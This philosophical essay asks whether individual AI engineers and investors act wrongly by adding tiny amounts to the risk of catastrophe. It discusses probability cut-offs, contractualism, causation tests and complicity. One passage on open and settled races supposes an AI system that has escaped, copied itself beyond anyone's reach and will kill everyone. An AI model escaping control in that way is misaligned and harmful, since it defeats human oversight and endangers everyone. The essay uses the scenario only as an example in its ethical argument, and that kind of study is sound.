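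The engineer needs a rule that lets her ignore the chance that she makes a difference. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes how such a rule would work. The catastrophe may happen whatever she does, only if she contributes, or not at all. If the probability that it depends on her is below the cut-off, she ignores that possibility. In the other two cases, taking the job affects only her salary, so under this rule she should take it.

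Kosonen objects that this way of dividing up the possibilities is arbitrary. A catastrophe could happen in many ways, and if we describe them in enough detail, the probability of each falls below the cut-off. The engineer could then ignore her effect even if she were likely to have one.

Grouping the possibilities by how good their outcomes are leads to a different problem, which is that the rule can favour the worse option. In Kosonen's example, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and the cut-off is just above 2 per cent. One space programme has a 3 per cent chance of extending our future to two billion years and a 2 per cent chance of extending it to five billion. A second programme has a 4 per cent chance of two billion years and a 1 per cent chance of five billion. The first is never worse than the second, and in one situation it gives us five billion years while the second gives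 us two. But under the rule we ignore both programmes' chances of five billion years, so we rank the second programme higher, by 1.04 billion expected years to 1.03 billion.

### Parfit's reactor engineers

Parfit (1984) gives the best-known objection to cut-offs in *Reasons and Persons*. He grants that worrying about a one in a million chance of killing a single person may be irrational, but argues that a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million people. Suppose that reactor designers ignored every chance of one in a million or less, and that each component of a reactor had a one in a million chance a day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the world would run this risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent.

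AI engineers can add up to a disaster in the same way as Parfit's components. Say 10,000 of them each add 1 in 10 million to the probability of catastrophe. A cut-off of one in a million excuses them all, but together they add

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000,

or 8.2 million expected deaths. The real total is probably higher, because the figure of 1 in 10 million assumes that others would replace 99 per cent of each engineer's effect, and the labs could hardly manage that if all 10,000 left. The cut-off would still excuse everyone if a million engineers each added as much, although together they would add 10 percentage points.

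Parfit concludes that we should count a tiny chance at its true size if it threatens very many people, or if people will take it very many times. The engineers meet both conditions. Even Émile Borel, a mathematician who thought people could disregard one-in-a-million chances in their own lives, set the limit for humanity as a whole a billion times lower.

### Acts, careers and groups

A defender of cut-offs could reply that Parfit is wrong to apply them to each small chance separately. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) cites a figure of roughly 1 in 10 million for the risk of a fatal injury on an American car journey. Someone who ignored that risk on every journey would never wear a seat belt, though over 50,000 journeys the risk adds up to about 1 in 200. As Kosonen explains, Monton and Smith therefore consider a person's similar choices together, and don't let her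 ignore a chance if the total is above the cut-off.

This deals with the driver but not with the engineer, because her 1 in 10 million chance already covers her whole career. She loses her excuse only if the cut-off applies to a group's combined chance rather than to hers alone.

In Kosonen's example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one costs its owner a little. If enough owners try, they will probably stop the asteroid. But if each owner ignores her own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, the owners have to ask whether they have a serious chance of making a difference together.

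Thinking about the group doesn't require anyone to pay the mugger. Even if everyone in the world paid him, the chance that anybody would get the happy days would still be tiny, because more payments don't make it more likely that he has magical powers. The engineers' chances do add up, since each of them makes the catastrophe a little more likely.

But it is hard to say where the group ends. With a cut-off of one in a million, an engineer could ignore what her team adds if it had nine members but not if it had eleven, even if her own work were the same. Kosonen asks whether the group includes children, future generations or intelligent aliens. If aliens count, whether we should try to stop an asteroid may depend on what is happening in a distant galaxy. If they don't, the inhabitants of many planets might each ignore a tiny chance of saving their own, and all the planets would be lost.

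Kosonen doesn't try to solve these problems, because a cut-off fails to excuse the individual either way. If people should consider the group's chance of making a difference, that chance is too large to ignore. If they should consider only their own chances, the cut-off leads them into disasters that they could have prevented. Someone who instead multiplies each chance by what is at stake never has to decide who is in the group.

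A cut-off for individuals would also give odd results. The investor who buys $10,000 of new shares adds about 1 in 50 billion to the probability of extinction, so the cut-off would excuse him even more easily than it excuses the engineer. It wouldn't excuse a lab that adds a percentage point, so the lab would be wrong to do something that each of its employees and shareholders is permitted to help it do.

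The rule would also discourage small contributions to safety. On Kosonen's figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by only 1 in 10 billion. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to dismiss such projects without also undermining the case for voting, seat belts and safer reactors.

### Who could complain?

The engineer could also argue in her defense that she raises each living person's risk of death by only 1 in 10 million, so none of them seems to have much of a complaint against her.

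Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, gives this defence some support. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody can reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) extends the theory to risky acts. This version is called ex ante contractualism because it judges an act by each person's prospects beforehand. The strength of a person's complaint against a risk is the strength of their complaint against the harm itself, multiplied by the probability of the harm.

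*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If death counts as 0, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and full health as 10, the first vaccine gives each child 8 points and the second gives an expected 9.99. Frick would choose the second, although about 1,000 children will die.

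An ex post contractualist, who looks at how people will actually fare, would choose the first vaccine, because under the second choice some child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg. But *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that if we allow ex post complaints, it is hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates.

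On Rüger's scale, the engineer's work gives each person an expected loss of 10 × 1/10,000,000, or a millionth of a point. If giving up her job would lower her own life from 9 points to 8.9, her complaint against leaving is 100,000 times stronger than anyone else's complaint against her staying. If different people's complaints may not be added together, she may stay.

The vaccine example is persuasive because each child who bears the risk also gains on balance. If everyone likewise gained on balance from AI, developing it could be justified and the engineer wouldn't need an excuse. Otherwise, she has to rely on the view that different people's complaints shouldn't be added together.

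But the refusal applies only to adding up different people's complaints, so one person may still add up all the risks she faces herself. If all the engineers stopped and nobody replaced them, each person would avoid a 10 per cent risk of death. Avoiding that risk is worth 1 point to her, ten times what an engineer would lose by leaving. She could therefore reasonably reject a principle that lets every engineer ignore her own part. With these numbers, the engineers' complaints would be stronger only if the total risk were below 1 per cent.

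Parfit thinks that when people lived in small communities, it made sense to look for someone with a serious complaint, because anyone who did great harm had to harm somebody badly. Now people can do great harm by harming many others slightly. In one of his examples, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves himself some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each. None of them has much to complain about, but together they lose over half an hour. If most people do the same, everyone has a long delay every day.

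### When everyone would die together

The engineer's risk is unusual because it would kill all its victims at once. A pollutant that gave each of 8.2 billion people an independent 1 in 10 million chance of death would also cause 820 expected deaths. It would almost certainly kill hundreds of people, so an ex post contractualist would object to it strongly. The engineer will probably kill nobody, and Francis notes that on many ex post views, all the complaints in such cases are weak. People who hold these views would condemn the pollutant but excuse a risk of extinction with the same number of expected deaths.

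Many critics of adding up complaints accept a compromise called partial aggregation. They count a smaller complaint only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest competing complaint. Enough lost limbs can then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies this idea to AI. A philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one in a million risk that an AI catastrophe kills 100 million people, saving 50 expected lives. Curran argues that philosophers who are sceptical about aggregation have reason to save the patients, because the research does so little for any one person. The engineer's case is different because she creates a risk and weighs it against her salary, whereas the philanthropist is choosing whom to help.

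Francis thinks small risks of death should count even when weighed against certain deaths. In his main case, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers all die. That chance amounts to 800 expected deaths, yet the standard ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans.

To show that they are wrong, Francis starts with a lottery that will kill exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. Surely we should stop it rather than save one Californian, even though each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. So their small risks must count. He then argues that the standing of one person's complaint shouldn't depend on whether other people would die at the same time. If the New Yorkers' risks count when 800 will die, they also count when either all eight million will die or none will, so we should protect the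 New Yorkers in that case too.

On this view, each person's complaint against the engineer is still weak, but we may add the complaints up because each concerns a death. Together they are as strong as the complaints of 820 people facing certain death, and far stronger than her complaint about losing her job.

Francis accepts an awkward consequence of his view, that enough trivial benefits can outweigh deaths spread out as tiny risks. He estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, and it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. Someone could similarly argue that AI's small conveniences outweigh its dangers. But as with the torturers' massages, that defence doesn't depend on how little the engineer contributes.

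Frick doesn't think weak complaints settle the matter either. Francis explains that Frick also recognises moral reasons to improve people's well-being, which can favour saving many unknown people over one known person. An engineer who relies on Frick's theory still has to consider the 820 expected deaths.

### Which tiny chances can she ignore?

An engineer doesn't have to worry about every chance she can imagine. Parfit thinks we can usually ignore very small ones, and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one stranger is hardly worth thinking about. Some chances are too obscure to estimate, and Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reason to treat very small probabilities as zero in such cases. For example, someone who fixes bugs in a weather app can imagine that one of her fixes will help a future AI take over, but she can just as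 easily imagine that it will stop one.

The engineer at the lab has better evidence than that, because her figure is her share of a risk she takes seriously. She can't observe a change of 1 in 10 million directly, but she can estimate it by dividing the larger risk, just as we can estimate the weight of a grain of rice too light for kitchen scales by weighing 500 grains and dividing by 500. Her inputs are guesses, but she should round the result down to zero only if she has separate evidence that her part makes no difference.

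## Can someone contribute to a harm without making any difference to it?

Even if the engineer has good evidence that her part makes no difference, so that her expected harm is zero, she may still help to cause the catastrophe, because someone can cause something without making a difference to it. Rivers gives a simple case in *Against Making a Difference*. Athena and Balthazar press their buttons at the same moment, and each button is enough to send Caspar a lethal electric shock. He dies exactly when and how he would have died if only one of them had pressed. Neither makes a difference to his death, but both seem to cause it.

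Describing a harm in more detail can reveal a difference that someone made to it, but this doesn't show that contributing requires making a difference. An engineer who speeds up a release by a minute does affect exactly when a catastrophe happens, but Caspar's death is the same in every detail either way. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, shows that on this approach, some people would also count as contributors when they aren't. Someone who runs a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air will slightly change the next drought without contributing to it. If changing a detail were enough, a safety engineer who delayed a launch by a week would count as a cause of the launch.

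### The NESS test

The legal theorist Richard Wright drew on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to develop a better test, which he called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act caused an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act.

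In Wright's example, two people separately start fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down. The first fire, together with the wind, oxygen and timber, was enough to destroy the house, and the wind, oxygen and timber would not have been enough without it. So the first fire was a cause, and the same argument applies to the second. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, but Rivers points out that they drop this question when there is more than one sufficient cause.

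The project that employs nine chip designers needs only five. If one leaves, the other eight will finish the chips, so no single designer makes a difference. But any designer and four of her colleagues are enough, and the four would not be enough without her, so each of the nine is a cause of the project's success. An engineer among thousands is a cause in the same way, as long as her work goes into the finished system. If her team drops her method before the final training run, she is not a cause of what the model does.

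Under NESS, an engineer can also contribute to a harm even if somebody else would have done her job. In another of Wright's cases, a gunman shoots a man who is about to drink poisoned tea. The gunman killed the man, even though the poison would have killed him anyway. The poisoner didn't cause the death, because the man never drank the tea. The engineer who takes the job is like the gunman. The candidate who would have replaced her caused none of the harm, because he never did the work.

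Rivers thinks we are responsible for a harm if we caused it freely and could have foreseen it, although we may be only slightly responsible if our part was small. But NESS counts too many things as causes. Gunnemyr discusses a railway worker who sends a late train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, and the train arrives exactly as late as it would have on the left-hand track. NESS makes her a cause of its lateness, because the train would not have reached the station by the right-hand track unless she had flipped the switch. By the same reasoning, an engineer who moves a training run to an identical data centre is a cause of the resulting model. Gunnemyr concludes that NESS identifies who was involved in the history of an outcome, which can matter for blame, but not who contributed to it.

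### Nefsky on helping

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky tries to distinguish contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones. In the standard case, from Parfit, 10,000 people can each add a pint to a water cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert, and each pint gives every man one more drop. Barnett argues that a drop can matter. Nefsky thinks a drop may make no difference to anybody's suffering, but that there is still a point in adding a pint.

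In an account she published in 2017, adding a pint could help to relieve the men if four conditions hold when you add it:

- adding it could be part of what causes their relief;
- it is possible that they will get relief;
- it is possible that they won't; and
- it is possible that they won't at least partly because too few people added water.

If an act could help in this way, that is a reason to do it.

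Another of her examples shows why the outcome has to be open. Ten thousand people have already filled the cart when you arrive with 10,000 pints of your own. You force your water in with a power hose, so most of what the men drink is yours. You are part of the cause of their relief, but your contribution is superfluous because, with the cart already full, they were in no danger of suffering for lack of water.

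Something other than water can also guarantee the outcome. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) imagines passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets, with infallible pumps that will start just in time if the passengers fail. A passenger's bucketful may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, even though the pumps would have kept it afloat if the bailing had failed.

The same account applies to harms. An engineer could help bring about a catastrophe if it is still possible for people to avoid it, and if one way they might avoid it is that too few of them do work like hers. "Possible" here means what it means when we are deciding what to do and treat ourselves and other people as able to choose. Nobody can help fill a cart that is already full, but a person may still be able to help fill one that we confidently expect others to fill.

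Nefsky thinks voters already reason like this. Before the 2016 American election, she suggested that many of Hillary Clinton's supporters saw their votes as small steps towards electing her, without imagining that one vote would decide the election.

### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, replace helping with a measure of how close an outcome is to happening or not happening, which they call its security. In their example, two engineers at a nuclear plant notice a fault, and each presses a button that shuts the reactor down safely. One press would have been enough, but each engineer made the safe shutdown more secure, because a disaster would then have required two people to act differently instead of one.

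On this account, you have a reason to choose one available act over another if doing so makes a better outcome more secure and a worse, incompatible outcome less secure. An outcome that happens is more secure when more would have to change to prevent it. An outcome that doesn't happen is less secure when more would have to change to bring it about. We measure how much would have to change by considering every combination of the choices open to the people involved.

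Suppose the nine chip designers are considering leaving a dangerous project, and nobody outside can replace them. One of them is certain that either all eight of her colleagues will stay or all but one will leave. In the first case the project has enough designers without her, and in the second it has too few even with her, so the expected difference made by her choice is exactly zero.

| Her colleagues | If she stays | If she leaves |
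|---|---|---|
| All eight stay | The project goes ahead, and five departures would stop it | The project goes ahead, and four departures would stop it |
| Only one stays | The project fails, and three more designers would save it | The project fails, and four more designers would save it |

Whatever her colleagues do, the designer's staying moves the project one person closer to success or one person further from failure. Since the project is dangerous, this gives her a reason to leave. On Nefsky's account, she also has a reason to leave, because the project might still fail for lack of designers. If only expected harm matters, she is permitted to stay.

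The security account also works for harms without a sharp threshold. Suppose 6,000 other people give water and the men count as fully relieved at 9,000 pints. If you add your pint, another 2,999 people would have to give theirs to reach that total, and if you don't, 3,000 would. The figure of 9,000 is arbitrary, but your pint would also bring full relief closer on any other reasonable figure. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this to an aeroplane that is clearly getting closer to a cloud even though the cloud has no sharp edge. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, extends the idea to cases in which there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful. The slow loss of trust in what people read online could be one of them.

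Gunnemyr and Touborg argue that people can have a reason to avoid contributing to a harm even when their own choice makes no difference to it. Their argument rests on the principle that if things turn out worse than people could have made them, at least one person failed to do what they had reason to do. Suppose three boat owners share a lake that will die if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint, and all three use it. No owner could have saved the lake by switching to a safer paint alone, because the other two would still have killed it. But together they could have saved it, so the principle implies that at least one of them had a reason to choose the safer paint. Since all three are in the same position, each of them had that reason.

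Gunnemyr and Touborg admit that intuitions conflict here. The third owner has no reason to pay more for safer paint if we take the other two owners' choices as given, but he does if we treat all three choices as open. Gunnemyr and Touborg prefer the wider view because only it fits their principle, but we could reject the principle instead. If each owner knew what the others would do, perhaps they went wrong by not trying to agree on the safer paint, like engineers who never ask whether their colleagues would leave with them.

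The security account has one clear advantage over Nefsky's. Two contestants on opposite sides of a wall win a million dollars each if they both raise a hand or both keep their hands down. Both raise a hand. Nefsky's conditions give each of them a reason to keep a hand down, because doing so could have helped if the other contestant had done the same, even though it would in fact have lost them the money. The security account gives no such reason, because it starts from what the other contestant actually does.

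### Machines and slippery floors

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, James Fanciullo asks what the point of a contribution is if nothing changes without it. He replaces the other donors in the desert with one machine, which will release either 9,999 pints or none. Nobody will notice your pint if the machine releases its water, and your pint alone won't relieve anyone if it doesn't. Adding your pint seems pointless, yet the men might still go without relief partly because they lack water, as in the original case.

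Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so the men would not be suffering from a lack of *acts* of adding water. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint as the human donors were. Your pint would do exactly what it did before, but on this reply you would have no reason to add it, even if everyone else on Earth would die without the water.

In Fanciullo's last case, the other donors are people again. They don't intend to give anything, but the floor is slippery and they may well drop their pints into the cart by accident. Dropping water into the cart is something they do, so Nefsky's account gives you as much reason to add yours as it did when the others were generous. Fanciullo thinks this gets the explanation wrong. He tentatively suggests that our reason to contribute depends on whether other people are willing to contribute if enough of the rest do.

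The designer whose colleagues will act as a block is in much the same position as the donor with one machine. The main difference is that she can talk to her colleagues. If she could change their minds, leaving might make a difference, and expected harm would then count against staying. If she can't, her reason to leave seems almost as weak as the donor's reason to add his pint.

Gunnemyr and Touborg reply that their account explains why machines weaken our intuitions. Their rule covers the choices open to people but doesn't settle whether we should also consider what a machine might have done. If we do, you have a reason to add your pint to those of the 9,999 machines, and otherwise you don't. In a lab where AI agents do much of the research, it would be strange if an engineer's reason to refuse disappeared because machines had taken over her colleagues' work while her own stayed the same.

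But an account that can give either answer doesn't much help someone deciding what to do. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists a 2024 reply by Gunnemyr and Touborg to Frank Hindriks, who objects that the account is too flexible and that it gives the wrong verdict when others are firmly unwilling to act. The second objection seems right in the lake case. If the other two owners would never give up the toxic paint, it is hard to see what the third would achieve by paying for a safer one.

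### A drop, a pint or a pint of sand?

Asker argues that the helping account also fails a test that Nefsky sets for other views. Some of those views say that we should take part in good causes whether or not our part has any effect. Nefsky objects that this doesn't give anyone a reason to donate water in particular, since you could take part by holding up a supportive sign. Asker turns the objection into a condition called Connectedness, under which an account must provide a reason specifically for the type of act that could bring about the outcome if enough people did it.

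That type is hard to specify. If it is "adding water to the cart", someone who adds a single drop has done it. But if all 10,000 donors did the same, the cart would contain one pint, and each man would get a single drop. If the type is "adding a full pint", someone who gives nine-tenths of a pint hasn't done it. Gunnemyr adds the case of a donor whose pint is full of sand. That donor would qualify if the type were "pouring one's pint into the cart".

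The engineer's job raises the same problem. "Writing software" is too broad, because it groups her with people who maintain weather apps. "Tuning the data pipeline at one lab" may be too narrow, because its absence is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. A defender of Nefsky can say that larger contributions give stronger reasons, so there is far more reason to contribute a pint than a drop. Asker accepts that this helps a great deal, but replies that it still doesn't identify the right type of act. It may be enough for practical purposes, because the engineer mainly needs to know how far her work advances a dangerous system, and she can ask that without first deciding what type of work it is.

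### What an unneeded contribution is worth

Even if the engineer has a reason to refuse the work, a good salary may outweigh it. Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside the question of how strong such reasons are. Nefsky thinks a reason to help is stronger if the outcome matters more, if the act could play a larger causal part in it, and perhaps if its chances are closer to even. For an engineer among thousands, the stakes are enormous but her part is tiny. Asker sees no basis for saying that a small chance of making a small contribution gives a strong reason while a small expected harm gives a weak one. If that is right, someone who finds the expected harm of her work too small to worry about can't consistently be much more worried about helping to cause the harm.

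Chappell goes further in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post responding to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman thinks that people who vote for a good party deserve credit for causing its victory, even if it wins by far more votes than it needs. Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless at least 50 people vote against it, and who will torture one puppy for each of those votes. You can see that 50 people have already voted against. Surely you shouldn't add a 51st vote.

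Chappell thinks the answer would be the same if voting meant giving up only a lollipop. Saving the world is worth far more than a lollipop. So if the value of contributing to an outcome is at all proportional to the value of the outcome, an unneeded contribution must be worth almost nothing.

This is a good argument against the view that being a cause is enough to give us a strong reason. It doesn't refute Nefsky, who can say that the 51st vote is superfluous because the first 50 are already in the box. But suppose everyone votes at the same moment, and you know that 60 other people will vote against destroying the world. Their choices are still open in the relevant sense, so you have a reason to vote on both the helping and security accounts, but the lollipop still seems to outweigh it.

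The argument is less convincing when someone contributes to a harm. Suppose Athena knows that Balthazar is about to kill Caspar, and somebody offers her a lollipop to press her button as well. Hardly anyone would say she may press it. One explanation is that contributing to a killing matters far more than contributing to a rescue. Another is that the act is wrong because she is willing to join in, which concerns her complicity rather than the worth of her causal contribution.

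Chappell could accept the second explanation, because he allows that people who make unneeded contributions may be acting badly for some other reason. He favours the philosopher Donald Regan's idea that we should be ready to cooperate with anyone else who is willing, to produce the best result we can together. Athena is not ready to do that, but an engineer who has asked her colleagues to leave with her, and would leave if enough of them did, is ready even if she ends up staying.

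### Open and settled races

On the helping and security accounts, a contributor has a reason to stop only while the catastrophe is avoidable. Suppose an AI system has escaped, copied itself beyond anyone's reach and become certain to kill everyone. An engineer who keeps improving similar systems no longer helps bring about the catastrophe, and an investor who buys the lab's shares doesn't make the catastrophe more secure. Under NESS, the work and money that went into the system before it escaped can still count as contributions.

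People who say that the AI race is settled usually mean only that nobody is going to stop. That is a prediction about what other people will choose, and these accounts treat those choices as open. So an engineer who keeps working because "it's happening anyway" can't use that prediction to show that her work is superfluous. She would have to show that the people involved can no longer stop the race.

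A lab has the strongest reason to stop while the race is still open. Suppose three labs are each certain to build a system that kills everyone unless they stop first. If one stops, the catastrophe still happens, but preventing it now requires only two labs to stop instead of three. All three therefore have a reason to stop. Under NESS, however, if one lab's system kills everyone before the others finish theirs, that lab caused the catastrophe. Its rivals, like the poisoner whose victim never drank the tea, did not cause it unless their research or competition helped to produce the winning system.

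The engineer takes a much smaller step. If 200 engineers would have to leave a lab to delay a release, 199 more would still have to leave after she does. Nefsky thinks duties in cases like this are imperfect, meaning that we have to refrain often enough over time, but a single act is usually not wrong. This fits someone deciding whether to drive on a particular Sunday better than it fits the engineer, because taking a job is one decision that commits her to years of work.

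A single investor's contribution is even smaller. If a lab needs $40 billion and raises $60 billion from people who put in $10,000 each, just over 2 million of them would have to withdraw before it ran short. Each investor's money is still a cause of what the lab builds, just as each designer's work is. Someone who buys existing shares is a cause only if the purchase raises the share price and the lab uses something it gains from the higher price.

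In practice, few acts will be wrong on these accounts but permissible on expected-harm reasoning. If a catastrophe has a threshold and the engineer doesn't know how many others will contribute, there is usually some chance that she will be pivotal, so expected harm already counts against her act. The accounts add something when she is sure that she won't be pivotal, like the designer whose colleagues will act together. They also add something when a harm builds up without a threshold, if Hedden and Barnett are wrong and single contributions to it make no difference.

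Even then, the reason to refuse is probably weak. An engineer with two equally good offers should turn down the one from a dangerous project that doesn't need her. If refusing would cost her a large part of her income, neither account shows that she must refuse.

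## Is it wrong to join a harmful enterprise whatever one adds to it?

If Athena presses her button for a lollipop while Balthazar kills Caspar, we may be disturbed by her willingness to join in, not by anything her button does. Some philosophers hold more generally that taking part in a wrong can itself be wrong, or can at least make someone answerable for it, even if the same thing would have happened without them. If they are right, an engineer can't defend her job just by showing that the lab doesn't need her.

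### Parfit's sets of acts

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If so, each of the thousand torturers acts wrongly, even if none of them individually makes the victim's pain worse.

Nefsky asks what makes an act part of a set of acts that together cause harm. A torturer whose notch makes no difference can say that the other 999 did the torturing. Parfit proposed further principles to settle who belongs to the group, but he later admitted that they left out acts that make no difference by themselves, which he had wanted to include. A lab employs cooks and accountants as well as engineers, and his original principle doesn't determine which of them belong to the group that endangers people.

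### Kutz and the Dresden bombers

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that whether someone belongs to an enterprise depends on what they intend. As Katz (2023) explains in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Kutz holds that people act together when they have overlapping ideas of a shared goal and each does something meant to contribute to it. Someone who fills a bucket with water so that his friends can build a sandcastle is helping to build it, but he wouldn't be if he meant to pour the water over a friend's head.

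Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considers inhumane and militarily worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one of them had not. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for what they did together, because each did his job in order to bomb Dresden and so can say "we did it". That includes an airman who opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge.

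Someone can be accountable without having done wrong. In another of Kutz's examples, two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a gardener's flowers while the other fetches the drinks. The second friend did nothing wrong, but he still owes the gardener an apology or some help with the cost, because it was his picnic too. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about the book, the Dresden airmen, unlike someone who was at home in Iowa, owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany.

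Accountability of this kind doesn't tell an engineer whether to take a job. If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would also be nobody left to apologise to, so she would have to make any amends in advance, perhaps by telling the public what she knows. Nefsky suggests how Kutz could argue from accountability to wrongness. The friend at the car had no reason to expect any damage, whereas someone who expects a joint project to do harm ought to stay out of it. Nefsky isn't sure that this works, since that person may also expect the harm to be the same if they stay out.

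Criminal law gives Kutz some support. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) describes a man who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. The man can be guilty as an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them. His state of mind matters more than whether his help was needed. According to Kutz, most American courts in 2007 required an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, while in Britain he only had to know that his acts would tend to help. If these tests applied to building dangerous AI, an engineer who dreads a catastrophe would not be an accomplice to it under the American test, but might be under the British one.

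### Can you take part without helping?

Nefsky's main objection is that it is hard to see how someone can do her part in a project if she adds nothing to it. Suppose each torturer gets fifty dollars for turning the dial one notch, and one of them agrees only after satisfying herself that her notch won't affect the victim's pain. She seems to be earning fifty dollars, not doing her part in torturing him. To call turning the dial her part, we have to assume that her notch helps to torture him, which she denies.

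Kutz sometimes allows that people can do their part without helping, as an IBM employee does by wearing a dark suit. But if that is enough, the people with water could do their part in relieving the thirsty men by wearing supportive T-shirts. They would have no particular reason to give up their water, and the men would stay thirsty.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, considers a newer proposal by the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren. They hold that anyone who adds to whatever does the harm or good, such as the water in the cart, takes part, regardless of intentions. Nefsky replies with an example in which two hikers are starving near a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another ten, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter, and $15.25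 still buys three bars. The proposal implies that she has a moral reason to put in her quarter, even though doing so would plainly be useless.

In Nefsky's other example, which concerns a harm, two villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and you get into the water to rescue him. Your body raises the water level by a tiny amount that couldn't affect whether he drowns. It would be absurd to say that you are taking part in drowning him, or that the rise in water level counts even slightly against going in.

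These are good objections to the idea that adding something is enough, but they are weaker in the engineer's case, because she is not like the passer-by with the quarter. Her employer gives her tasks because they advance its plan, her code goes into the model, and her work would be needed if enough of her colleagues left. So she is doing her part even in the sense Nefsky requires, and on Nefsky's account of helping, that may already count against the job.

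Nefsky also distinguishes harms that people can still prevent from harms that are already inevitable. She thinks that even the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial when the victim's agony is certain, but she doesn't claim that her account of helping explains why. So she leaves room for the view that an engineer should take no part in the catastrophe, even if the engineer is right that it is inevitable.

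### Complicity by degrees

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that an accomplice must make a causal contribution. As Katz explains, they hold someone responsible for complicity if she acts voluntarily, her act contributes to another's wrong, and she knew or should have known both that it was a wrong and that she would contribute to it. Her act counts as a contribution if it could have been necessary in some realistic course of events, even if it made no difference.

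One way to judge how wrong it is to contribute is to multiply the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. The contribution shrinks as more people contribute, and as more chance events and other people's choices come between the act and the wrong. This differs from an expected-harm calculation if we measure the engineer's contribution by her share of the work, because we then don't subtract the harm a replacement would have done. Her figure is 82,000 expected deaths, rather than the 820 left after that subtraction. It measures how deeply she is involved, not how many deaths she would prevent by leaving, and it should be reduced because executives and users make choices after her.

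Katz applies the account to a shopper, Carla, who finds a beautiful dress in a chain store and learns that slaves made it. The store would go on stocking the dresses as long as 10,000 people a year bought them, and a million do. Katz argues that buying one would make Carla complicit, though only very slightly, because her money would be part of what keeps the trade going. Whether she may buy it therefore depends on what she would give up by refusing. If a fair-trade shop sells an equally good dress at the same price, she should buy that one. If the fair-trade dress costs three times as much and she is a mother on a tight budget, she may buy the slave-made one for her daughter's first day at school. If she could easily afford the more expensive dress, Katz leans towards saying that she should buy it, but isn't certain.

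Katz adds that knowingly buying the dress can compromise Carla's integrity and show disrespect for the slaves. But he thinks this disrespect is more like an offence than a clear moral wrong. So these concerns give her an extra reason to refuse, but they don't make a tiny contribution seriously wrong.

On this account, an investor may have less excuse than an engineer, even though he contributes less. He can usually buy shares in another company with similar prospects, so he is like Carla when the two dresses cost the same. An engineer who turns down a job at a lab may give up a large part of her income.

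### Harming people or buying from those who do

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson objects that a simple ban on complicity would forbid almost everything. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and nearly every product reaches us on vehicles that burn their fuel. Yet we don't think buying a can of vegetables is wrong.

Budolfson thinks it matters whether the people acting together are the main cause of the harm. Voters who elect a brutal official are the main cause, and so are gang members who beat a man up. Each gang member seems to violate the man's rights even if the others would have hurt him just as badly. People who buy from a wrongdoer usually aren't the main cause. Australians and New Zealanders buy meat much as Americans do, but Budolfson says that farmers there generally treat animals better, so he mainly blames producers and government policy for the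 cruelty on American farms. By this test, a lab's staff are more like the gang, and people who use its chatbot are more like the meat buyers.

He then proposes that an act is more objectionable the more essential the harm is to it. A harm is more essential the more the world would have to change for the act to succeed without it. Suppose two skin creams involve equal amounts of harm. A factory makes one from the bodies of innocent people, killing one person for every 100,000 bottles. The other is an ordinary cream, and its harm comes from the misconduct of its suppliers and of oil companies. Even if your purchase changes nothing, you should choose the ordinary cream, because its makers could produce it without hurting anyone.

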